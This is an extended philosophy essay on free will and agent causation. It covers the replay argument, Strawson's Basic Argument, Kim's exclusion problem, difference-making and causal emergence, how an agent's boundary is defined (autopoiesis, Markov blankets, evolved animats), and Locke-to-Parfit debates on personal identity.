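Peter van Inwagen's replay argument is about whether agents control their undetermined decisions. Suppose Alice is torn between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth, though nothing determined that she would. God then returns the universe to the moment just before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times. If Alice tells the truth in 700 replays and lies in 300, she seems to have had a 70 per cent chance of telling the truth each time, and no more control over her decision than over how a die lands.

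A coin weighted to land heads 70 per cent of the time would give a similar record, usually between 670 and 730 heads in a thousand tosses. So we cannot tell from the frequencies alone whether Alice caused her decisions or whether they just happened. People are often predictable, and even Reid allowed that one can reason from their motives to their actions "with great probability". This gives us reason to expect the frequency to settle, though an agent-causal theorist might deny that it would.

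Christopher Franklin accepts that Alice's decision is a matter of chance but denies that this takes away her control. He relies on the event-causal theory, on which controlling an action is just having one's reasons cause it. If Alice tells the truth, her reasons for doing so cause her to, and if she lies, her reasons for lying do, so she is in control either way. Markus Schlosser objected that Alice still cannot select which of her abilities she will exercise. Van Miltenburg and Ometto think this misses Franklin's point, because on the event-causal theory selecting an option is just acting on one's reasons for it. They add that a compatibilist can say the same under determinism. If control is just causation by one's reasons, it does not matter whether that causation is chancy, and a libertarian who uses this defence loses the main reason for wanting indeterminism.

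Agent-causal theorists reply instead that whether Alice decides to tell the truth or lie is not a matter of luck, because she herself causes the decision. Critics, including van Inwagen and Mele, answer that the same problem arises for her causing it. Everything about Alice is the same in every replay up to the moment of decision, yet in some replays she causes a decision to tell the truth and in others a decision to lie. The agent-causal theorists' best response, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if causing a decision is exercising free will, the replays differ in how she exercises it. This is consistent, but it will convince only those who already think that an agent who causes a decision thereby controls it. Van Inwagen himself still believes in free will, because he thinks we have good reason to believe that people are morally responsible.

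There is also little evidence that agents cause anything in the required way. Derk Pereboom thinks free will would require agent causation. He also thinks such causation would have to be exempt from the laws of nature, and that our best evidence is against such an exemption. Clarke disputes that agent causation would need to be exempt. Some libertarians instead cite what deciding feels like as evidence, though many philosophers find it incredible that we could learn about the laws of physics from this feeling.

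### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson set out to show that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do, whether or not determinism is true. The argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) runs roughly as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do results from how you are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, in at least some mental respects.
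3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making yourself so.
4. You could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values that you already had.
5. You would then have to be truly responsible for those preferences and values too, so you must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

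Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible for heaven or hell to be a just reward or punishment. He accepts that people can change themselves, but thinks that what they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on how they already are. Adding chance would not make them truly responsible, since nobody is responsible for the outcome of a random process.

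Compatibilists reject step 2. They think a person is responsible for an action if she acts without compulsion, threats, hypnosis and the like, however she came to be who she is. Strawson grants in *The Bounds of Freedom* that this is correct in one sense of "responsible", but denies that this sense is the unqualified responsibility most people believe they have.

Most libertarians also reject step 2, but for a different reason. Those who believe in agent causation think that an agent can control which action she performs even if she did not make the character her reasons come from. Her character may explain why she was tempted to lie without settling whether she would. These libertarians can accept step 1 if "results from" means only that her reasons help to explain the action, but they must deny it if the phrase means that her mental state made the action inevitable, which Chisholm denied.

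Strawson considered a similar proposal, in which a self separate from the person's character decides how to respond to that character's promptings. He replied that this self's decisions also result from how it is, or else partly from chance. An agent-causal theorist will answer that the self has the power to decide either way, and that this power does not fix which way it decides. The dispute then returns to Alice's replays and whether anything other than character and chance can settle a decision.

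Robert Kane thinks that people form their own characters through difficult choices in which the outcome of their efforts of will is not determined. Strawson took him to accept step 2 and to claim, against the rest of the argument, that people can be responsible for how they are. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, finds this reading highly dubious, because Kane denies that responsibility for every free action has to come from earlier free actions. If Hartman is right, Kane also rejects step 2.

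Hartman thinks common sense does not clearly support step 2 in any case. Suppose two citizens pass a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help. The other had a bad one and walks on, though he would have helped if he had been brought up like the first. We ordinarily give the helper more credit, even though his upbringing was a matter of luck. But we also tend to think luck should not affect how much credit people deserve. Strawson's premise fits the second intuition and conflicts with the first, so he needs a further reason to prefer the second. This removes the support he drew from ordinary thinking, though it does not refute him.

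Even if the Basic Argument is sound, people may still cause their own actions. Leo may have had no say in how honest he is, but he could still cause his decision to tell the truth. The argument counts against the further claim that causing the decision makes him ultimately deserving of praise for it.

### One more factor

Van Miltenburg and Ometto also object to agent-causal theories on grounds that do not depend on ultimate responsibility. On most of these theories, they say, an action is free if the agent did it for a reason, the past did not determine it, and the agent caused it. These conditions are independent. Water, for example, presumably causes salt to dissolve, but it doesn't control anything in the way an agent does, and it may have no alternative. O'Connor allows that intentional activity may occur without agent causation, and Clarke takes his account of acting for reasons from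 the event-causal theory. Van Miltenburg and Ometto argue that both therefore add agent causation to an action that was already intentional.

Steward does better, since in her theory an agent can cause only what the past has left open. But a radium atom also settles whether a Geiger counter clicks, and nobody thinks the click is up to the atom. She tries to explain the difference by the animal's control over its parts, yet she finds similar control in whirlpools. Van Miltenburg and Ometto think the missing element is acting for a reason, and that an agent-causal theorist has to explain acting for a reason in terms of the agent's causing. They do not offer such an explanation and leave open whether there is one.

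Davidson's climber illustrates the difficulty of explaining how letting go differs from losing one's grip. He is holding another man on a rope. His wish to be rid of the man unnerves him, and his hand opens. Clarke requires an agent's reasons to cause her decision in an appropriate way, so he still has to say what makes a way appropriate, as Davidson did. O'Connor can say that the climber did not cause his hand to open. That seems true, but an opponent who asks how the two cases differ wants to know what makes it true.

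## Whether a whole agent can cause anything beyond its parts

Many philosophers doubt that a whole animal can control its own parts, as Steward's theory requires, because the parts already seem to cause all the animal's movements, leaving nothing for the whole animal to do. For example, when a woman raises her arm to stop a taxi, neurons in her brain set off motor neurons, which make her muscles contract.

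### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed this doubt into an argument against non-reductive physicalism. On that view, mental states are not identical to physical states but supervene on them, so a person's mental states cannot change without some physical change. Non-reductive physicalists also believe that mental states cause behaviour. Applied to the woman's intention to raise her arm, the exclusion argument runs:

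1. Her intention supervenes on a state of her neurons and is distinct from it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and for the movement of her arm this is the same neural state.
3. If a state is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So her intention does not cause her arm to move.

Kim believed in mental causes and therefore, according to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), rejected non-reductive physicalism. If the intention is identical to the neural state, premise 1 is false, and the intention causes whatever the neural state causes. But different neural states can realise the same intention on different occasions, so the intention does not seem to be identical to any one of them.

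Premise 3 is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a broader version, which says that events cannot have more than one sufficient cause. There are exceptions, such as two marksmen whose bullets each suffice to kill the same man, but it would be strange if every human action involved a coincidence like that. Karen Bennett argued in 2003 that causes at different levels are not like the two marksmen, who act independently, because an intention depends on the neurons that realise it. If she is right, cases like the marksmen do not support the exclusion principle.

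### Excluding the agent

The argument also threatens the woman herself. What she is like as a whole depends on the state of her parts, and if her neurons suffice for the movement, the exclusion principle leaves her idle. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* (2024), argues that the complaint about the agent missing from the event-causal theory has the same structure. It arises because three claims conflict with the exclusion principle:

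- Mental states cause the results of actions.
- Agents are distinct from their mental states and belong to a different level.
- Agents cause the results of actions.

Philosophers have used the exclusion principle to argue in opposite directions. Melden and Hornsby start from the agent's activity and conclude that a theory in which desires are the causes must be wrong. Others start from nerves and muscles and worry that these leave the agent no role. If both sides accept the principle, neither is likely to persuade the other.

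Himmelreich matches each way out of the conflict with a position in the philosophy of action. Pure agent-causal theorists deny that mental states are the causes. Velleman denies that the agent is on a separate level, since he identifies her with a state that plays her role. Some event-causal theorists deny that agents are causes, while others could say that agents and mental states are different kinds of cause. Himmelreich reads Clarke as holding this last view, on which the agent causes herself to act on certain reasons and those reasons trigger the movement. One can also reject the exclusion principle, an option that Himmelreich thinks philosophers have neglected in the debate about agents.

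### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), reject Kim's version of the principle because they think that causes make a difference to their effects. On their definition, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

- In every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
- In every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

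They borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things. The pigeon pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red made the difference to whether the pigeon pecked. Its being crimson was sufficient for the peck but did not make the difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used these recordings to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing can produce the same average, so a single intention can have many neural realisations.

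Suppose a monkey can reach left or right. Three firing patterns, N11, N12 and N13, realise the intention to reach left, and two others, N21 and N22, realise the intention to reach right. On one occasion the pattern is N11 and the monkey reaches left. The intention meets both conditions, because the monkey reaches left with any of the first three patterns and right with either of the other two. N11 meets only the first condition, because without N11 the pattern might have been N12, and the monkey would still have reached left. So the intention caused the reach and N11 did not, even though N11 was sufficient for it.

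This result depends on what would have happened in nearby situations. If even a slight departure from N11 would have made the monkey fumble, while leaving its intention the same, then N11 also made a difference. List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if it would still hold under small changes in how the cause is realised. They show that a realisation-insensitive higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. In Kim's argument, the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. List and Menzies hold that whether either kind of exclusion occurs depends on the particular system, so analysing the concept of a cause cannot settle it.

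In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List applies the same reasoning to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which preparatory brain activity began before people felt an intention to move. He argues that this activity was not a difference-making cause, partly because people could still abort the movement after the activity had started.

Many of Kim's critics do not go as far as List and Menzies. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* contrasts List and Menzies with "conciliationists", such as Bennett, who hold that the mental state and its physical realiser both cause the effect. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* calls it independently plausible that whatever is causally sufficient for something is a cause of it, which would make N11 a cause of the reach again. N11 is also the obvious cause on a process theory of causation, since the physical process that moved the monkey's arm started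 in N11, not N12. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, accepts that causes make a difference but develops another version of the idea, which calls into question List and Menzies' claim that the exclusion principle is false.

A reductionist can object even if List and Menzies are right about difference-making. The average firing rate is also a property of neurons, and it makes a difference to the reach just as the intention does. The example therefore shows that the cause is coarser than N11, but not that it is anything over and above the neurons.

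Himmelreich suggests extending the theory from intentions to agents. A woman's presence would cause her arm to rise if the movement depended on her presence and not on her exact mental states. But if she had been standing in the street with no intention of stopping a taxi, her arm would probably have stayed down, so her presence does not meet the first condition. Himmelreich takes an agent at a time to be a bundle of properties, including her mental states at that time. A bundle that includes every detail of her mind, however, is too specific to meet the second condition, since she would have raised her arm even if she had been thinking about lunch. A less detailed bundle might work, such as her being someone who wants a taxi and is ready to hail one, but that is a state of the woman, which an event-causal theorist can accept as the cause.

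### Changing the higher level alone

The monkey example assumes that one can change the intention and see whether the reach changes. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that interventionists are not entitled to this assumption. On Woodward's original conditions, an intervention on the intention must not affect the reach except through the intention. But whatever changes the intention from left to right also changes the firing pattern, say from N11 to N21. The pattern may also cause the reach, which would give the change a second route to the monkey's arm. An experimenter cannot block this route by keeping the pattern at N11, because the intention would then stay the same too. So nobody can intervene on the intention, and on Woodward's definition it does not cause the reach.

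Woodward revised the condition in 2015. The condition was meant to rule out confounders and other separate causes, and he argued that the states on which an intention supervenes are not separate from it in the relevant sense. Under the revised condition, an intervention on the intention may also change those states, and the experimenter has to control only for causes of the reach that can vary independently of the intention. Setting the intention to "right" then means setting the pattern to N21 or N22. Either works, provided that both make the monkey reach right.

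Baumgartner replied that this revision makes the test too easy to pass. If the firing pattern alone caused the effect and the intention did nothing, every permitted experiment would have the same result as if the intention were a cause, so the revised test cannot distinguish the two cases. An interventionist can answer that if no possible experiment distinguishes them, there is no causal difference to find. This answer is convincing if causation is a matter of what would happen under interventions, but not if, as Kim thought, it is one thing producing another.

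### Measuring causation at two scales

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that a higher-level description of a system can contain more causal information than a lower-level one. To find their measure, effective information, one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and calculates how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one.

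Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If one sets each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state one set leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four, and none in the fourth:

effective information (four states) = 2 − (3/4 × 1.58) ≈ 0.81 bits

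Now treat states 1 to 3 as a single state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If one sets A and B equally often, the next state is uncertain by 1 bit, and knowing which one was set removes all of that uncertainty:

effective information (two states) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The coarse description gains about 0.19 bits because it ignores the random movement among the first three states. Hoel and his colleagues call such a gain causal emergence. A brain might be similar, with noisy individual neurons but fairly reliable transitions between intentions and actions.

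The objection is that the two calculations use different interventions. The first sets each of the four states equally often, which puts the system in A three quarters of the time, whereas the second puts it there half the time. Setting state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time gives 1 bit in the fine description too (about 1.79 − 0.79). Setting A three quarters of the time in the coarse description gives only 0.81 bits. The whole gain therefore comes from changing how often each state is set. When the distributions match, grouping states can never increase the information, because it only discards detail. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the uniform distribution is not part of the system under study.

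Hoel defended the measure in 2017 by comparing coarse descriptions to codes that let a noisy channel carry as much information as it can. The system in the example can carry at most 1 bit, and the coarse description reaches this limit with a simple uniform distribution. This is a good reason to use the coarse description, but the limit also belongs to the four-state system. Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He now starts from axioms about causation, treats the scales of a system as slices of one larger object, and calculates what each scale contributes, so he doesn't have to choose one scale as the place where causation happens. But a score that averages over a system's states still has to weight them, and a critic can ask what justifies the weights.

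### Eight criteria for organisms

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, propose eight criteria that would together make a whole organism a cause of what it does. They use "agent causation" for a power of the whole system that does not reduce to the powers of its parts, though its parts realise it. The criteria are meant to answer three threats to this power: that what the organism does is determined by its environment, by some part of it, or by its smallest constituents.

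Three criteria address the environment. *Thermodynamic autonomy* means that the organism stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings behind a boundary, such as a cell membrane. *Persistence* means that its pattern of organisation lasts while its atoms come and go. *Endogenous activity* means that it initiates some of its behaviour. Brain-imaging studies suggest, for example, that task-specific activity is typically only 1 to 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas. These criteria give good reason to look for causes inside the organism, but a reductionist can accept all of them and say that the causes are neurons.

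The fourth criterion, *holistic integration*, is meant to stop anyone from singling out one part as the cause. Biologists know the pathway by which a bacterium detects food and changes how it swims. But the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how this pathway works, so the same chemical can have different effects on a hungry cell and a well-fed one. This counts against crediting the behaviour to one pathway. However, as Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, it does not show that the bacterium does anything beyond what its interacting parts do together.

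The next two criteria are directed at Kim. *Low-level indeterminacy* means that the complete physical state of a system does not fix its next state. Potter and Mitchell base this on quantum mechanics, and argue that the indeterminacy leaves room for higher-level organisation to influence what happens. But physics still gives probabilities for the next state. If the organism changes those probabilities, it violates physical laws, and if it does not, it is hard to see what it adds. *Multiple realisability* supports their case better. A neuron that fires when it receives enough signals within a short period does so regardless of many details of their timing, so its firing depends on the overall pattern. This is essentially List and Menzies's argument, with the same strengths and weaknesses. List and Menzies considered only deterministic causation, so the argument probably does not need indeterminacy.

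*Historicity* means that an organism's states get their meaning from the past. A bacterium swims towards a chemical because doing so helped its ancestors to survive, and Potter and Mitchell conclude that its inner signals have causal power solely because of what they mean. But an exact copy of the bacterium, assembled by chance a minute ago, would swim towards the chemical in the same way. History explains why a bacterium with this structure exists, but the structure itself seems to be enough to produce the behaviour. Potter and Mitchell would say that this omits the structuring cause, which explains why the system responds to the signal as it does. Kim could accept this cause and still deny that the signal's meaning is a further cause of the bacterium's present movement.

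The last criterion, *agent-level normativity*, means that things are good or bad for the whole organism. Natural selection favours or eliminates whole animals, and neurons do not have desires. Potter and Mitchell argue that an intention has no causal power by itself, and that when all of an agent's psychological states work together, with their meanings, this "just is agent causation". Mele could accept almost all of this, since he also thinks only agents have intentions and act on them. But O'Connor would not call it agent causation, because the agent's states still cause the action.

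Potter and Mitchell treat the criteria as matters of degree and suggest that researchers could use measures of causal emergence to assess some of them. Potter limits the idea of agency in his thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), where he argues that the evidence does not support literal claims that organisms purposively control their own development.

### A model with two sets of laws

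Ohmura and colleagues think that multiple realisability and integration cannot make the higher level a cause, and they offer a simple proof. Let x be the lower-level state of a system, such as the activity of its neurons, and let X be a higher-level state that supervenes on it, so that X = b(x) for some function b. Suppose X appears in the law that governs the lower level. Leaving out inputs from elsewhere, the law is

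x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t)

Since X_t = b(x_t), one can replace X_t and get

x_{t+1} = p(x_t, b(x_t)) = p′(x_t)

The new law p′ makes the same predictions without mentioning X. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the causes without causing anything. The proof makes Kim's worry precise, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a cause. According to List and Menzies, X can make a difference even though one can write the law without it.

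Ohmura and colleagues' own model adds a higher-level component that does not supervene on x. They call it an index sequence, and it works like a list of instructions that says which equation the system should try to satisfy. For example, it might require two networks, X¹ and X², to give the same result in either order:

X¹X² = X²X¹

The difference between the two sides is an error, which the lower level reduces by adjusting x, much as a thermostat reduces the difference between the actual and the desired temperature. The index sequence, c, has a law of its own:

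x_{t+1} = p(x_t, error_t)

c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)

Here the error depends on both x and c, and w stands for other variables outside x. When c changes, the system starts to move towards a new target. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the "I" that initiates actions. In their account, the "I" changes the agent's beliefs and desires, and these changes then affect the body. They compare the first step to agent causation and the second to causation by mental events.

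Baumgartner's objection would not apply to the model, even without Woodward's revision, because an experimenter could change c while holding x fixed. But this is possible only because c does not supervene on x. In a physical system, something must store the index sequence, perhaps a set of neurons or a memory chip. If we add the state of that store to x, along with the other variables, a single physical law covers the whole system, and the proof about X applies again. A programmable thermostat has the same structure, since its schedule changes the target temperature by one rule and its heater reduces the error by another. The schedule does not supervene on the room's temperature, but it supervenes on the physical state of the thermostat.

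Ohmura and colleagues also say that the "I" changes beliefs and desires in response to experience. However, the law P contains no term for x, so experience could affect c only by affecting w. Even if they added the missing connection, the model would describe one part of an agent setting targets for another. They would still have to show how this amounts to the whole agent controlling its parts. If c is physical, it is one of the parts. If it is not, they must give up the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, which they want to keep.

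## What marks off an agent and makes it last

To ask whether a whole agent causes anything beyond what its parts cause, we must know which things are its parts. A bacterium's membrane is part of it and the sugar drifting past is not, but sugar it has just absorbed is harder to classify. We must also know whether the agent that finishes an action is the one that began it. Both questions are partly about causes, since the first concerns which processes keep one another going and the second concerns which later states arise from which earlier ones.

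### Making one's own boundary

A desk, a lamp and a pen form a workplace for the person who uses them, but nothing in the objects marks them off from the rest of the office. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue that an agent's boundary cannot be like this. If it depended on an observer, that observer would also be an agent with a boundary, which would depend on another observer, and so on. Strictly, this regress shows only that some agents must mark themselves off from their surroundings, not that all of them must. Barandiaran and colleagues make it a condition for every agent, which they call individuality, and add two more. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Normativity means that it regulates this exchange by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. They apply the conditions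 to particular interactions:

| Interaction | Individual? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water passing into a cell by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| A person's Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mother cat warming her kitten (the kitten's part) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

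A living cell's metabolism produces its boundary, a membrane that keeps the cell's chemicals close enough together for the metabolism to continue. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise it to any network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps to keep at least one other going, and would run down in isolation. They think habits or patterns of brain activity might form such a network, so an agent need not be alive. It need not have beliefs or desires either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory of action can accept this, provided it claims to explain only intentional agency.

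Self-production is not enough for agency. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares a bacterium with a candle flame, which is also a unity that interacts with its surroundings. The flame's heat melts the wax that feeds it, but the flame does nothing when the wax runs low. Ezequiel Di Paolo calls the missing capacity adaptivity, and a bacterium has it because it swims to where there is more food.

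The network test can also give surprising boundaries. A spider's web falls apart unless the spider repairs it, and the spider starves without the web, so the web seems to belong to the network. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such things are part of the agent. Tomczyk accepts a similar result, arguing that a group, or a person together with a device she uses to think, can be an agent even though the whole is not alive.

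### Who is the active one?

Barandiaran and colleagues considered two causal definitions of asymmetry and rejected both. The first, which takes the agent to be whatever supplies the energy for an interaction, fails for a gliding bird. Gliding is something the bird does, even though it travels mostly on the wind's energy and steers with slight movements of its wings. The second takes the agent to be the system whose changes statistically predict what happens next. By this measure, a woman diving off a cliff is almost indistinguishable from a woman falling off it, except for a split second at the edge, because gravity and the air dominate both descents.

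They settled on modulation, which they regard as a weaker notion than causation. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment, then

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because the changes on each side depend on both sides. Q stands for the conditions under which the two sides interact, such as the diver standing on solid ground. In the last equation, the agent's state changes some of these conditions during a period T, as when the diver's muscles push her off the ground and into free fall.

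An interventionist would still call this causation, because changing S would change p. A more serious difficulty, which Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge, is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. If she treats it as a variable, the symmetry may return, and an observer again decides which side is active.

Davidson's climber poses a problem for the normativity condition. On the full definition, a change in how a system interacts with its environment is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. When panic opens the climber's hand, it rids him of a dangerous weight, so the movement seems adaptive. If one replies that the panic helps him only by luck, the theory must explain what it is for a change to serve a norm in the right way, just as the standard theory must explain what it is for an intention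 to cause a movement in the right way.

### Markov blankets

Karl Friston and others look for an agent's boundary in the statistics of a system, using the Markov blanket, a concept Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables whose values make everything else in the model irrelevant to predicting it. In a causal graph without loops, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

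*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that a burglar, a cat or a power surge can set off. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he sometimes mistakes his tinnitus for it. The blanket of John's phone call contains the alarm and his tinnitus. Once you know the state of both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't help you predict whether John will phone.

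Friston proposes that the blanket around an organism's internal states is the organism's boundary. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states affect directly, and active states, which they do not. Given the blanket's states, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. One objection is that every variable in the graph has a blanket, including John's phone call, so having one cannot distinguish agents from other things.

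Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" shows how much a blanket depends on the modeller's choices. Particles moved through a fluid and affected one another at short range until they formed a blob. Friston then chose the eight most densely coupled nodes as the internal states and traced the blanket around them, which somewhat resembled a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find the resemblance unsurprising, because densely packed particles with short-range forces mostly affect their neighbours. They also note that he chose the internal states before finding the blanket, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different graph. They conclude that blankets are useful within a model, but treating them as real boundaries requires further philosophical premises.

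Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between the two uses. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that loosely defined blankets obscure the difference between observing and intervening. A simple case supports this argument. If A causes B and B causes C, then B is the blanket of A. If C causes B and B causes A, then B is still the blanket of A, and all the probabilities can be the same. In that case, the probabilities alone cannot show which side of the boundary is acting on the other.

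### Tracing a movement back into the agent

A shop door that opens when someone steps on the mat has a boundary and a motor, but it only passes on the latest input. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) tried to measure what more an agent might contribute. They used simulated creatures, called animats, small enough to analyse completely. Each had a brain of up to eight on/off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes.

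An animat lived at the bottom of a grid 16 units wide and 35 high. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and it had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor came on when a block was directly above it. One motor moved the animat left and the other moved it right, and if both or neither were on, it stood still. There were three versions of the task:

- *Baseline*: catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, with two sensors.
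- *One sensor*: the same blocks, with only one sensor.
- *Hard task*: catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid blocks of sizes 2 and 3, with two sensors.

Every version requires some memory, because an animat cannot tell from a single reading which way a block is drifting, but the last two require more. For each version, Juel and colleagues evolved 50 separate populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations, with the more successful animats leaving more descendants. By the end, 49 of the 50 baseline lineages and 48 of the hard-task lineages had reached a success rate of 80 per cent, but only 11 of the one-sensor lineages had.

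To find the cause of a movement, Juel and colleagues looked at the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier. For each group of these nodes, they calculated how strongly the state of the motors pointed back to the state the group had actually been in. In simplified form, the strength is

α = min_Ψ log₂ [ p(earlier state | motor state) / p_Ψ(earlier state | motor state) ]

Here p_Ψ is the probability that remains after splitting the link between the two states into independent parts, using the split that makes the least difference. The actual cause is the group with the highest α. The probabilities come from the complete rules of the animat's brain, so they also depend on what the brain would have done in other states.

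In one example, an animat moved right because its left motor was off and its right motor was on. The left motor was off because one sensor and one hidden node were on, with a causal strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor was on because the same sensor was on and two other hidden nodes were off, with a causal strength of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the motors had the same cause as the right motor's state and added another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each figure equally among the nodes in the cause, so the hidden nodes receive about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits.

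The animat's other sensor was connected to both motors but was not part of the cause. Seventeen steps later the animat moved right again, this time partly because that sensor was off. The wiring shows what can cause such movements in general, but the causes of a particular movement also depend on the brain's state at the time.

Juel and colleagues then treated all the nodes that had contributed to the movement as the new effect and looked for its causes one step earlier. They repeated this until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 steps. If a movement is purely a reaction to the latest input, the first step back contains only sensors, and the chain ends there. The more a movement is caused from within, the more of the chain's strength lies in hidden nodes, which can retain the effects of earlier inputs and internal states.

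The one-sensor animats relied most on their hidden nodes, both in the immediate causes of their movements and along the whole causal chain, presumably because memory made up for the missing sensor. These results come only from the 11 successful lineages, so they describe what success with one sensor required rather than what evolution usually produced. The hard-task animats had longer and more varied causal chains than the baseline animats. Their hidden nodes contributed more along the chain, but so did their sensors, so the hidden nodes' share was no higher. An agent's past can therefore have more influence on its actions without making the agent less dependent on its senses.

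It is less clear whether a hidden node is a source of action. Its state may result from what a sensor detected several steps before, and Juel and colleagues leave open whether the causes of a cause also count as causes of its effect. They also count sensor readings as external, although an animat that has moved under a block is partly responsible for what its sensors detect. They decided in advance which nodes made up the agent, but suggest that a similar causal analysis might find an agent's borders too. The animats are not agents by the standards of Barandiaran and colleagues, because they do not maintain themselves and the experimenters decided which blocks they should catch.

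### The same person later

An agent whose past helps cause its movements must have lasted for some time. John Locke gave the best-known account of what it takes for a person to last in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. On his view, you are the person who did something in the past if your consciousness extends back to doing it, which most readers take to mean that you remember it. If a prince's consciousness passed into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince and accountable for what the prince had done.

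Thomas Reid objected to Locke's memory criterion with the story of a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. On this criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Later philosophers avoided this contradiction by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories.

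Joseph Butler had raised a different objection, that memory presupposes identity because you can remember doing only what you yourself did. Sydney Shoemaker answered it in 1970 by defining a broader relation, quasi-memory, in causal terms. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman seem to remember hailing a taxi in Rome. Even if she once hailed one there, she is not remembering it, because that experience did not cause the apparent memory. Shoemaker's definition requires the earlier experience to cause the later apparent memory in the right way, but it does not require that the same person had both. He extended the idea to other mental states, so that a person lasts as long as her earlier beliefs, intentions and character give rise to later ones in the right way. Shoemaker therefore has to explain what "the right way" is, as Davidson has to for action.

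Normally, the right way involves the same brain continuing to exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked why this should matter. He imagined a machine that records the exact state of someone's body, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars. The original's childhood still causes the replica's childhood memories, but through a scanner and a radio signal. Parfit argued that any reliable cause would be as good as the normal one, much as someone with reliable artificial eyes could still be said to see. He did not even require reliability for what matters in survival, because an unreliable process that happens to work has the same result.

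### One cause, two successors

A machine that can build one replica can build two. Parfit's discussion of a divided brain shows that the same problem arises even if we insist on a more normal cause. Suppose each half of a woman's brain could sustain all her memories, intentions and character, which is not true of real brains. Surgeons transplant the halves into two new bodies, and two people wake up, Left and Right. The woman had intended to go to Paris on Friday, and through the surviving brain tissue this causes both Left and Right to intend to go. If causal continuity of this kind is enough for identity, then

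Left = the woman

Right = the woman

It follows that Left = Right. But Left may reach Paris while Right misses the train, and one may die while the other lives. They are two people, so at least one of the equations is false. The causal facts give no reason to choose between them, so causal continuity cannot be enough for identity, since a cause can have two separate effects but one person cannot be identical to two people.

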